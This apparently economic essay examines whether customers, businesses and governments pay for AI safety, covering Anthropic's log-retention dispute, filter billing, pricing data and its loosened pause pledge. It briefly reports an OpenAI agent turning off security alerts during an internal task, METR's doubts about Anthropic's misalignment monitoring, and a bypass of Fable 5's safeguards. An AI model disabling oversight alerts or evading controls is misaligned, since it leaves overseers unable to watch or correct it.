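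The people who switched may not have gotten a safer policy. Altman said that OpenAI's contract contained the same core protections, and ordinary subscribers could not check how the military used either company's models. Customers were mostly rewarding a public refusal, much like the German shoppers who paid for a carbon offset regardless of how much carbon it covered.

Still, customers who pay no premium can help fund a company's restraint if enough of them switch. Anthropic's lost contract was worth up to $200 million. To replace that revenue, it would need about 830,000 extra subscribers paying $20 a month for a year, and more to cover the cost of serving them. Anthropic has not published how many subscribers it gained from the dispute, so we can't tell whether they made up for the lost contract.

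Customers can also influence the company they leave. After the criticism, OpenAI amended its contract to prohibit intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through data bought from commercial sellers, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's Department of Defense Partnership Backfires*. Lost customers were only one source of pressure, and OpenAI made the change within days, before it could know how many would stay away.

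## How businesses and governments buy AI, and how they differ from consumers

A consumer can change AI assistants in an afternoon, but a bank that wants to use a new model may need approval from its security, legal, compliance and purchasing staff, any of whom can hold up the sale. In *Cross-Functional AI Risks Are Driving Security Purchase Decisions Well Beyond the CISO*, Heyman (2026), an analyst at the research firm Gartner, warns companies that sell security products not to pitch only to the head of security, because a wider committee of executives now makes the decision.

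Organisations have more to lose from a failure than most consumers, and more staff to look into the risk. That makes them the most promising customers for safer AI. So far, though, they seem to have treated safety mainly as a condition of buying at all, and there is little sign that they pay more for it.

### From security review to renewal

A large purchase often starts with a security review. The seller fills in a questionnaire about where it stores data, who can read it and what it does after an incident. *Enterprise AI Due Diligence*, a guide for AI sellers, describes a 20-question version and stresses that buyers want evidence rather than promises.

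Sellers face harder questions when the product is an agent that can open files and operate other software. 张 (2026) writes in *AI越来越聪明，大模型却要为安全买单了*, a Chinese business article, that the seller then has to prove that the agent's permissions are limited, that someone monitors what it does, and that it can't switch off the controls. Buyers have good reason to ask about the controls, because in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had turned off automatic alerts to the company's security team during an internal task.

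The buyer may also issue a formal tender, which lists what every bidder must provide. Some tenders ask for a red-team report, the results of a test in which people attack the system as an adversary would. 张 reports that 8 percent of corporate AI tenders required one in mid-2026, up from 1.6 percent a year earlier. 张 took these figures from an episode of the podcast B2B SaaS Talks, which attributed them to a quick Gartner survey, and 张 gives no sample size. If the sample were 125 tenders, the increase would be from 2 to 10. Even if the figures are right, most tenders did not require a report.

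Next, the two sides negotiate a contract that covers how long the seller keeps the customer's data, when it can cut off service and who pays if something goes wrong. According to 张, Anthropic's contract allows it to suspend customers if it reasonably suspects a security threat or a breach of its rules, without compensating them for their losses. The clause mainly protects outsiders, but the buyer bears the cost of mistaken suspensions. If a firm earns $200,000 a day from a product built on the model, a mistaken two-day suspension could cost it $400,000.

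Liability determines how much a firm weighs harm to outsiders when it buys AI. Suppose an AI agent has a 1 percent chance each year of doing $20 million of damage to people outside the firm, and a safeguard would remove that risk. The safeguard is worth $200,000 a year to those people. If the firm expects to pay only a quarter of the damage in fines and compensation, the safeguard is worth $50,000 a year to the firm. In Tsoy's model, firms bear the whole cost of accidents, so it would be worth the full $200,000 to the firm.

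Buyers usually run a pilot before committing. An employee of a large Chinese AI company told 张 that customers test several models and pick whichever works best, but also check whether a model can do real tasks reliably and under control. The employee said that customers often delay signing, ask for a new assessment or choose another supplier because of safety concerns. This is one seller's impression and isn't backed by a count of lost sales.

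The largest customers commit to spending a set amount each year in return for a discount of about 15 percent. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays reporting by The Information that Anthropic ends the discount as soon as a customer uses up that amount, while OpenAI gives the customer the rest of the month and one more to negotiate. Without the discount, the customer pays about 18 percent more for the same work, so each renewal is a good time to compare suppliers. A firm that accepted a safer but more restrictive model last year has to decide again whether the added safety is worth the restrictions.

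### A condition of buying or a reason to pay more

Suppose an AI service would save a bank $6 million a year, and two suppliers offer equally capable models for $4 million. The bank can't use one supplier because its data storage would break confidentiality rules. The other supplier can charge almost $6 million, since the bank's only alternative is to go without.

This premium lasts only until the other supplier fixes its data storage. Competition then pushes the price back towards $4 million, even though the bank cares about confidentiality as much as before. Safety has become a requirement that every serious bidder meets, so nobody can charge extra for it.

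To keep earning a premium, a supplier has to exceed the minimum requirements in ways its rivals can't easily copy. If two suppliers both meet the bank's rules but one lowers the yearly chance of a $50 million data leak from 0.5 to 0.3 percent, the difference is worth $100,000 a year. That would justify a 2.5 percent premium on a $4 million contract, if the bank believes the numbers.

As of October 2026, Zhang had found no public evidence that an AI company had used safety to charge more or keep customers. People in the Chinese AI industry said that safer products can command higher prices, but they published no data. Most large contracts are private, so some buyers may be paying a premium for safety that outsiders don't know about.

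A seller can still profit from meeting an entry condition, because doing so wins sales it would not otherwise make. Entry conditions also give buyers a strong bargaining position when a safety measure conflicts with their own rules, as Anthropic found in 2026.

### The dispute over 30 days of logs

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day storage of prompts and responses for its most capable models, starting with Fable 5. This overrode its existing zero data retention agreements with some businesses, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Nothing changed for consumers, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

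Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Each attempt may look harmless, but the pattern is obvious to someone who reads them together.

Many customers accepted this reasoning and still had trouble using the models. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that storing data with another company required these customers to notify their own clients, change contracts and meet internal rules on storage and audits. Many also have rules about who may read legally privileged documents, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and Anthropic's reviewers lacked the clearance that the customers' own staff had.

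These customers had alternatives. Anthropic did not apply the same rule to the latest version of Opus, its less capable model, and OpenAI announced zero data retention for its models in August, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. Less than a month later, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the system that keeps the logs in the customer's own cloud account. An early version reached customers in late November.

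Until the system is ready for them, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. The three arrangements divide the work and the risk differently:

| | Logs held outside the customer's control | Logs held by the customer | Temporary zero retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the logs | Anthropic or a cloud company | The customer | Nobody |
| Who builds and runs the detection software | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, without stored logs |
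| Who investigates a warning | Approved reviewers | The customer's staff | Nobody can review past requests |
| Paperwork for a new data supplier | The customer bears it | Mostly avoided | Avoided |
| Protection against attacks spread over many requests | Strongest | Depends on how the customer responds | Weakest |

Anthropic doesn't charge for the new system, and customers probably pay their cloud provider little to store and move the logs. Suppose a firm uses 100 billion tokens a month, each token takes up 4 bytes, and storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte per month. The logs would then take up 400 gigabytes and cost $8 a month to store, while the tokens would cost at least $1 million at Fable 5's prices. Even if scanning and moving the logs cost 100 times as much as storing them, the total would be less than 0.1 percent of the AI bill.

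Staff time may cost more. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the customer's security team now has to deal with the alerts. If a full-time analyst costs $150,000 a year and the alerts take up half of that analyst's time, the firm pays $75,000 a year to handle them. A large bank already has a security team, but a small company may not.

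Under the new system, the logs now protect the customer better than they protect third parties. If a criminal steals a bank's login, the bank has a strong reason to investigate. If the bank's own employee is using the model to attack someone else, the bank may be reluctant to find out. Anthropic gets an alert too, but it can't read the conversation that triggered it. The safety of third parties therefore depends partly on the customer's honesty and competence. It is probably reasonable to rely on a closely supervised bank for this, but less reasonable to rely on an unknown company.

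The temporary exemption was a bigger concession. Anthropic had argued that it could not reliably detect sophisticated misuse if it checked each request separately and then deleted it, yet it now agreed to handle some customers' requests that way for months. Those customers may be unlikely to misuse the AI themselves, but attackers can steal their logins.

Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that international regulators consider systemically important. Wells Fargo's head of information security said the result was "exactly what we asked for". Another customer said it could now use AI in regulated parts of its business where it couldn't before. Anthropic chose to publish these testimonials, but they suggest that removing an obstacle can bring in new business even if the seller doesn't charge a premium.

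Businesses accepted monitoring once they could control the data, and some contributed months of work to its design, so the case doesn't show that they refuse to support safety for third parties. But the monitoring cost them little money and also helped them catch intruders. No customer had to choose between a cheap model and a more expensive one whose only advantage was protecting third parties.

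### What a blocked request costs

Organisations that pay by the token also have to consider how a supplier bills for requests that its filters block or pass to a weaker model. A request with 20,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens costs 30 cents with Fable 5 and 15 cents with Opus 4.8, the model that receives the requests Fable 5's filters redirect.

If the firm sends a million such requests a month and the filters wrongly divert 2 percent of them, 20,000 requests go to the weaker model. A supplier could bill for them in several ways:

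| What the supplier could charge for | Cost per diverted request | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 |
| The weaker model's work | $0.15 | $3,000 |
| The weaker model's work at the stronger model's price | $0.30 | $6,000 |
| The weaker model's work, plus the stronger model's reading of the input | $0.35 | $7,000 |

If the supplier charges less for diverted requests, it loses revenue on every false alarm, so it has a reason to make the filter more precise. False alarms cost it nothing at full price until customers complain or leave.

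If blocked requests are free, attackers can test the filter without paying. An attacker who tries 500 versions of a 20,000-token request would pay $100 if the supplier charged for reading each one. That is too little to stop a determined criminal, but it would discourage some casual attempts.

When a request is wrongly blocked, a consumer on a flat monthly plan loses time but pays no extra fee. A business can lose both time and money spent on tokens, and the lost time may cost more. If 1 percent of the 20,000 diverted requests each take an employee ten minutes to fix, the firm loses about 33 hours a month.

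### Which suppliers businesses pay

The best public record of businesses switching between AI companies is payment data from Ramp, an expense-management company that tracks which of its customers pay each AI supplier. In January 2026, 19.5 percent paid Anthropic and 35.9 percent paid OpenAI, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026). By April, Anthropic led OpenAI by 34.4 percent to 32.3 percent, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). Anthropic's share reached 43.8 percent in August.

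Between January and April, Anthropic gained 14.9 percentage points, while OpenAI lost only 3.6. Many of Anthropic's new customers must have been new to paying for AI or have added a second supplier, unless OpenAI was replacing departing customers almost as fast as it lost them.

The figures are also weak evidence about safety. Anthropic was growing quickly in January, before its dispute with the Pentagon became public. It kept growing during the summer, when the 30-day log rule was in force, although by August its share was rising by only about a third of a percentage point a month. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, saw "mediocre adoption of Fable 5" and growing use of cheaper models, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. The logs, the filters or the price may have put off some buyers, but the payment data can't separate these causes.

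Ramp's customers are more likely to use AI than American firms in general. In January, 46.8 percent of them paid for it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a nationally representative Census Bureau survey, found that 18 percent of American firms used AI in at least one part of their business between November 2025 and January 2026. Ramp's index also records whether a company pays a supplier but not how much it spends, as The Decoder notes, so a firm with one $20 subscription counts as much as one that spends $10 million a year.

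Spending is very uneven. Parekh reports that more than 1,000 firms each spent over $1 million with Anthropic in the year to June 2026, and more than 100 of them spent over $10 million. A 5 percent safety premium would cost each of these largest customers at least $500,000 a year, enough to justify a serious search for a cheaper supplier.

### How price affects their choices

Two studies of OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models, seem to disagree about how much price matters. *State of AI* (2026) compared prices and usage across models and found that models priced 10 percent lower were used only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more. It concluded that demand was not very sensitive to price.

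That conclusion is too strong. Better models tend to cost more and attract more users, so comparing models can hide the effect of price. A restaurant's most expensive dish may also be its most popular, but diners might still order it less often if its price rose.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, made a fairer comparison. Several companies often host the same openly available model and change their prices from day to day. Comparing usage of the same model across hosts kept its quality constant. The estimated price elasticity was just above one, so a 10 percent price cut increased a host's usage by slightly more than 10 percent.

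At that rate, a host that raised its price by 5 percent to pay for safety would lose a little over 5 percent of its usage, and its revenue would barely change. But the estimate covers only the short run, and customers have more time to leave before an annual contract comes up for renewal. We can also learn little from it about Anthropic or OpenAI, because companies that keep their models private rarely change the price of an existing one. Demirer and colleagues warn that they could not completely rule out other influences on price and demand.

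It is surprising that customers didn't respond even more strongly, since they could get the same model elsewhere. One reason may be that hosts differ in speed and reliability. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) suggests other reasons firms are slow to switch between models, including the cost of moving and the testing they have already done. A company that has spent three months checking a model's answers to insurance questions won't repeat that work to save a few dollars.

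Large price differences can overcome this reluctance. In autumn 2026, OpenAI halved the price of its new models for customers who reached them through intermediaries such as OpenRouter. OpenRouter said more of its customers then chose OpenAI. CodeRabbit, a code-review service that spends tens of millions of dollars a year on AI, bought most of it from Anthropic in the spring and from OpenAI by the autumn. Price may not have been its only reason for switching, but the switch shows a major customer can move within six months.

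### How easily firms switch

Leading models lose their position quickly. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60 percent of its usage, and none of them existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point during the year.

This turnover makes firms look less loyal than they are. A supplier can lose market share without losing customers, as ChatGPT has in the consumer market, for instance if its rivals win most of the new business. Demirer and colleagues found that new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet mainly took usage from older versions of Sonnet. More generally, little of the demand for a new model comes from rival developers' customers, according to MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*.

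Records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service cover more established firms. In any month up to mid-2025, more than half of them used only one model. Most of the others did more than 90 percent of their work on one model and seemed only to be experimenting with any others. But Azure mainly offered OpenAI's models at the time, so many of these firms were choosing between products from the same company.

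A safer supplier can benefit from this inertia, because its customers won't leave over a small premium. It also protects a less safe supplier that won the customer first, because a firm that learns about a better safeguard still has to repeat its security review and testing before it can switch.

### Whether capability explains the choices

Capability matters a great deal to buyers, especially for programming. Developers on OpenRouter moved from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 and then to versions 4 and 4.5 soon after each release. In a survey reported by Supply Chain Dive, nearly half of business software buyers said they had changed suppliers to get better AI features.

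Buyers don't always want the most capable model. Demirer and colleagues measured capability with an index that combines eight tests. In December 2025, the best available model scored above 0.7, while 90 percent of the text processed on OpenRouter went through models that scored about 0.6 or lower. People used much weaker models for translation and trivia than for programming. For many tasks, several models are good enough, so buyers can choose among them based on price, privacy or safety.

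By itself, capability as measured by test scores also accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in model prices. Openly available models cost around 90 percent less than private ones with the same score, but their share of usage on OpenRouter was only 25 percent at the end of 2025, down from 45 percent in August.

Some of that gap could be what customers pay for safety that protects them. Demirer and colleagues suggest that customers may distrust how open models handle privacy, or may value a known brand and better customer support. The private models may also be better in ways the tests don't measure. If a private model costs $1 and an equally high-scoring open one costs 10 cents, the data don't show how much of the 90-cent difference comes from each of these explanations. There is also no evidence in the data that customers pay for private models in order to protect strangers.

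Three of the study's four authors have ties to companies that sell AI services (Fradkin to Amazon, Tadelis and Peng to Microsoft). Their data are still more informative than a survey because they record what developers did. Finding out whether safety influenced developers' choices would require comparing equally capable models with different safeguards, or following customers after a single safeguard changed.

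### What a careful buyer can check

An organisation can check more than a consumer can, but most of what it can check concerns its own protection. It can run a pilot to see how often a filter blocks its staff, and an audit to see who opened its files. Some failures also come to light on customers' own computers. In September 2026, reports revealed that ZCode, a coding tool from the Chinese company Zhipu, had been sending users' files to the cloud in the background. Zhipu apologised and changed the tool.

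No customer can check in this way whether a supplier's safeguards would stop a stranger from building a weapon. Anthropic's safety reports offer some information, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of them. In a review published in May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument about the catastrophic risk from using AI to automate research. METR later updated that review and expected Anthropic to change its public report too.

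In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals that nobody had given them. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low. It based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

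METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A buyer who had read only the public report would have had too favourable an impression of the monitoring.

Anthropic discloses some of its failures. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's risk report revealed this gap in its safeguards. But customers could learn of it only because Anthropic found it and chose to publish it.

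More openness can also create risks. When METR studied how fast Anthropic was developing AI, Anthropic removed many details from the published study. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

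Third-party safety is therefore still a credence good, even for a bank with hundreds of security staff. A red-team report helps, but it covers only the attacks the testers tried. If even METR can't confidently confirm a model is safe, a purchasing department has little basis for paying one supplier more than another for safety.

### Organisations and consumers compared

| | Consumers | Organisations |
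|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed by a failure | The user or strangers | The organisation, its clients or strangers |
| Who pays | Nobody on a free plan, otherwise the user or an employer | The organisation |
| Liability | Usually limited to their own conduct | Can include fines and compensation to clients |
| Information | News, advertising and experience | Also questionnaires, audits and pilots |
| Switching costs | Hours of effort and lost chat history | New reviews and testing, though less for users of a marketplace |
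| Contract length | Usually a month | Often a year for large commitments |
| Bargaining power | Can leave or protest | Large customers can negotiate terms |

Bargaining power may be the most important difference. Participants in Zou's survey valued a plan without human review at $11.20 a month. Large businesses persuaded Anthropic to build a system that needs no review by its staff, and they pay Anthropic nothing extra for it. A customer with enough bargaining power can get protection by threatening not to buy, so one that pays no premium may still value safety.

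Small firms have more in common with consumers. They are unlikely to have a compliance department or a say in how a supplier designs its safeguards. But they benefit when a feature that a large customer demanded becomes standard, as long as they can afford to use it.

The employees who use AI can also want different things than the organisation that pays for it. A security department may insist on strict filters that annoy the programmers, who don't bear the consequences of a leak. The programmers' complaints are then poor evidence of what the organisation would pay for.

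### Governments that want fewer restrictions

Government buyers, by contrast, can press sellers to weaken safety. CP24 (2026) reports that the Pentagon warned Anthropic to relax its safeguards or risk losing its contract. The Pentagon later carried out the threat, so safety for third parties was a reason for this customer not to buy.

A government's size makes its demand to drop a restriction hard to refuse. If a supplier keeps the restriction and loses a contract worth $200 million in revenue at a 30 percent profit margin, it gives up $60 million in profit. Its other customers would together have to pay $60 million more to make up the loss. People the government might watch or attack have no part in the negotiation.

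Some buyers who care about preventing harm still want fewer restrictions. Security teams need to study attacks to stop them, and biologists need answers that a broad filter might block. Anthropic offered the less restricted Mythos 5, at the same price as Fable 5, to the US government, selected security partners and approved biology researchers.

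## Whether AI developers keep bearing the cost of safety

When buyers cover only part of what a safeguard costs, the developer has to cover the rest, as many sellers did in the laboratory markets. For an AI company, the largest burden is often delay, because a developer that holds back a model gives up sales and may let a rival get ahead.

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training the first Claude, but Amodei chose to keep testing it because he feared that releasing it would start a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. The company had only about 50 employees, so its founders and investors bore most of the loss.

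### The pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. The policy listed dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards a model with each capability would need. Anthropic pledged to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The pledge put no limit on the commercial cost of safety, since a pause might last a week or long enough for the company to lose its place among the leading developers.

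The policy led Anthropic to spend money on safeguards. In May 2025, the company introduced stricter security and filters against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) described the costs as "reasonable" but gave no figure. The company has kept these safeguards and promises to maintain or improve them.

The pledge to pause did not last. Anthropic replaced it on 24 February 2026 with a policy that asks less of the company in some ways and more in others:

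| | Before February 2026 | From February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause development and deployment | No automatic pause |
| If competitors are less careful | The same rules apply | Anthropic doesn't promise to meet its own recommendations for the industry |
| Safeguards for much more capable models | Required, but largely undefined | Public goals that are not "hard commitments" |
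| Regular risk reports | Not required | Every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests had proved ambiguous, because a model could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge without clearly being dangerous. Governments had acted slowly. One company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND, for example, describes its highest standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible". Anthropic was therefore partly giving up a promise that it might have been unable to keep however much it spent, which is different from refusing to spend the money.

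Competition was another reason. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. An executive also said that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

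This is the same replacement argument as in the vaccine markets. It may be sound here, because a pause by one company might achieve little. But Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". Anthropic loosened its promise because of what rivals might do, before any had forced it to choose.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi says many outsiders think that Anthropic broke its word, and asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. Eadicicco and Goldman point out in *What the Anthropic AI safety saga is really all about* that the policy change came in the same week as the Pentagon's ultimatum. Anthropic risked a $200 million contract by refusing the Pentagon's terms, but it would not keep a pledge that might have made it lose the lead. This suggests that a company may accept a loss of known size and still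 refuse one without a limit.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had added a clause on competitors to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs how it handles dangerous capabilities. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly.

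A clause that lets a developer drop a safeguard if a competitor does costs nothing to adopt, but it can lead careful companies to follow a careless one. Suppose four developers each spend 2 percent of revenue on a safeguard and will continue only while the other three do. If one stops, the other three may stop too, even though each was willing to keep paying.

Conditional promises can also help. If each of the four would bear the cost only as part of a group, a promise to match the others lets them all begin. Anthropic's new policy includes such commitments, which apply only when the company is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, scorns a similar pledge that Anthropic made in June 2026 to slow down if every rival did, arguing that Anthropic would never have to keep it because at least one rival would always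 refuse.

The replacement argument is weaker when the rivals are followers who learn from the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't copy or learn from them. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have nothing newer to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. American developers would lose some revenue, though not necessarily to Chinese rivals. However, this argument assumes that the whole American industry slows down, so it applies less if Anthropic slows down while OpenAI and Google don't.

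### The delay and release pause of November 2026

Nine months after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic slowed down without waiting for its rivals. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for AI legislation and said that Anthropic had taken its own first steps towards following them:

- It moved the start of pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if its safety work isn't ready.
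- It stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on more capable ones. Safety research is exempt.
- It moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security, as La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports.

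These steps mainly protect third parties, and in theory customers have the least reason to pay for that kind of safety. It is harder to say how much Anthropic is giving up by taking them.

The delay in pretraining may have little effect on how fast AI advances. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

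The 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic kept to it for years. Lifland's group estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result isn't independent confirmation.

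The commercial cost could range from trivial to substantial. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $183 million a day. If the next model would raise revenue by 10 percent, Anthropic would lose about $770 million in revenue by releasing it six weeks late. If the company made up most of that time and released the model only three days late, it would lose about $55 million.

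Outsiders can't check which is closer to the truth because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see training begin. Tech Trenches does accept that Anthropic delayed something, because it had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic still released its current products. Fable 5.2 went on sale three weeks before the announcement, so the release pause affects only later products.

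Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to the Associated Press, but the rise does not show that investors reward safety. The index company MSCI added the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy them. Investors had also been able to read about the pretraining delay in the prospectus since October, so the price should already have reflected it.

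An earlier delay probably hurt Anthropic more. In October, Amodei wrote that the company had held back Mythos from February to June and had likely given up much of a several-month lead by doing so.

### What other developers did

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, and critics of Amodei's essay contrasted this with his call for a slowdown. The busy schedule doesn't prove that Google spent less on safety, because a company can pay for testing and security without delaying releases, but it explains why a rival might worry about waiting. By February, the chief executives of both Google DeepMind and Anthropic had suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor.

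OpenAI published its own statement on the same day as Amodei's essay. The company said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other leading developers to make the same commitment. According to Tech Trenches, the statement sets no threshold, timeline or means of enforcement, so it's hard to see what OpenAI would have to give up, or when.

Anthropic, and then OpenAI, made a more concrete commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. thezvi calls this an excellent commitment, but says both companies have trade secrets to protect and have given evaluators less access than they promised.

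Developers also copied some earlier safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety policies similar to Anthropic's within months of Anthropic announcing its own in 2023, and some companies later added filters against biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require large developers to publish such policies. These developers can no longer save money by having no policy, though they may still be able to write a weaker one.

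The measures with the clearest records have fared very differently:

| Measure | Cost to the developer | Who else paid | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back the first Claude, 2022 | Probably billions of dollars | People who would have used it | Temporary |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 | Unlimited if a pause became necessary | Customers, if a pause delayed new models | Dropped in February 2026 |
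| Anthropic's filters for chemical and biological weapons, 2025 | "Reasonable", with no figure | Users with wrongly blocked requests | Yes |
| Anthropic holds back Mythos, 2026 | Much of a lead of several months | Customers who had to wait | About four months |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, 2026 | At least six weeks | Customers, if the model is late | Due to end in January 2027 |
| Anthropic pauses general releases, 2026 | Lost sales of new models | Customers who have to wait | No end date |
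| Anthropic and OpenAI admit outside evaluators, 2026 | Staff time and risk to trade secrets | Nobody obvious | Partly |

The safeguards that lasted had a cost that Anthropic could estimate and build into its normal operations. Delays lasted only until the company decided it was ready. It abandoned its most open-ended promise. This pattern could be a coincidence, since there are so few cases and most come from one company, but it fits Anthropic's explanation that it wanted commitments it could achieve alone.

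### Whether a reputation for safety pays

Developers may be willing to bear the cost of safety because they expect to earn the money back. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic wanted to show that a company could build carefully and still succeed commercially, and to make AI companies compete on safety.

A reputation for safety could help a developer win customers who can't inspect its models and attract skilled researchers who prefer to work at a careful company. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and finances, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

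Eadicicco and Goldman describe one company that kept to a principle and another that relaxed one. Apple refused to help the American government unlock a killer's iPhone after a 2015 mass shooting. It faced heavy criticism, but privacy later became part of its brand. Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, relaxed its rules in 2013 to let sellers use outside manufacturers. The change upset many small sellers but helped Etsy grow to about 8 million active sellers. Apple's case is more encouraging for AI safety, but its privacy features protect the people who buy its phones.

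A company can also lose its product if a safeguard fails. Shortly after Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026, the US government learned of a way around its safeguards and ordered Anthropic to block access by foreign nationals. Anthropic had to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer to comply. The company argued that the technique had exposed only minor, previously known flaws. A developer that expects governments to react like this has a reason to pay for safeguards even if its customers don't care about them.

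Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, an article in his business newsletter Stratechery, argues that Anthropic's advantage is that it believes in its own commitment to safety, and that this belief gives it licence to pursue its business interests aggressively and even to challenge the government. He sympathises with cynics who see the company's warnings as marketing, since it called its Mythos model too dangerous to release and then sold a version of it two months later. But he found the model impressive and could accept that the cautious launch was justified.

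If he is right, the belief that leads Anthropic to spend money on safety can also justify spending less on it. People convinced that their company is the most responsible can see every gain in market share as good for the world. Anthropic reasoned this way in February when it argued that a careful developer that fell behind could no longer do useful safety research.

Revenue from good products may also pay for safety, with a reputation for safety contributing little. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which thezvi considers slow for the company. He attributes this mainly to a period when its models were weaker relative to its rivals', and he expected Opus 5.5, released in September, to restore growth. Customers had no obvious reason to think that Anthropic had become less safe that summer. If sales depend on model quality, the money for safety could disappear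 when a rival builds a better model.

A reputation for safety can also substitute for safety itself. Customers mostly see announcements, so a company can earn as much credit for a cheap measure as for an expensive one, as with carbon offsets. Tech Trenches points out that the four-month delay of Mythos got a defensive social media post months later, while the six-week pretraining delay got an essay and widespread headlines.

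A commitment to safety is harder to fake when it is expensive. According to TIME, many people who work on AI safety trusted Amodei more because he had held back Claude in 2022. Holding it back resembles the early loss a seller takes to build a reputation in Shapiro's theory. But the loss proves only that Anthropic was careful at the time. By 2026 a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe developer.

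A company that adopts a safeguard could also recover the cost by persuading lawmakers to require it, since smaller rivals may struggle to afford it. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, accuses Amodei of this, arguing that rules for leading developers would let established companies write the terms and shut others out. Such a requirement could still make third parties safer, but the company's willingness to pay would depend partly on having fewer competitors.

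### Why a few rich companies are a weak test

Shleifer's theory differs from Dewatripont and Tirole's on what happens to ethical behaviour when profits fall. Anthropic's experience can't show which is right, because the company hasn't been short of money. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and still held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Those reserves alone could have covered a $770 million loss on safety every quarter for more than 40 years. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter, and in November it went public in a share sale worth $81 billion.

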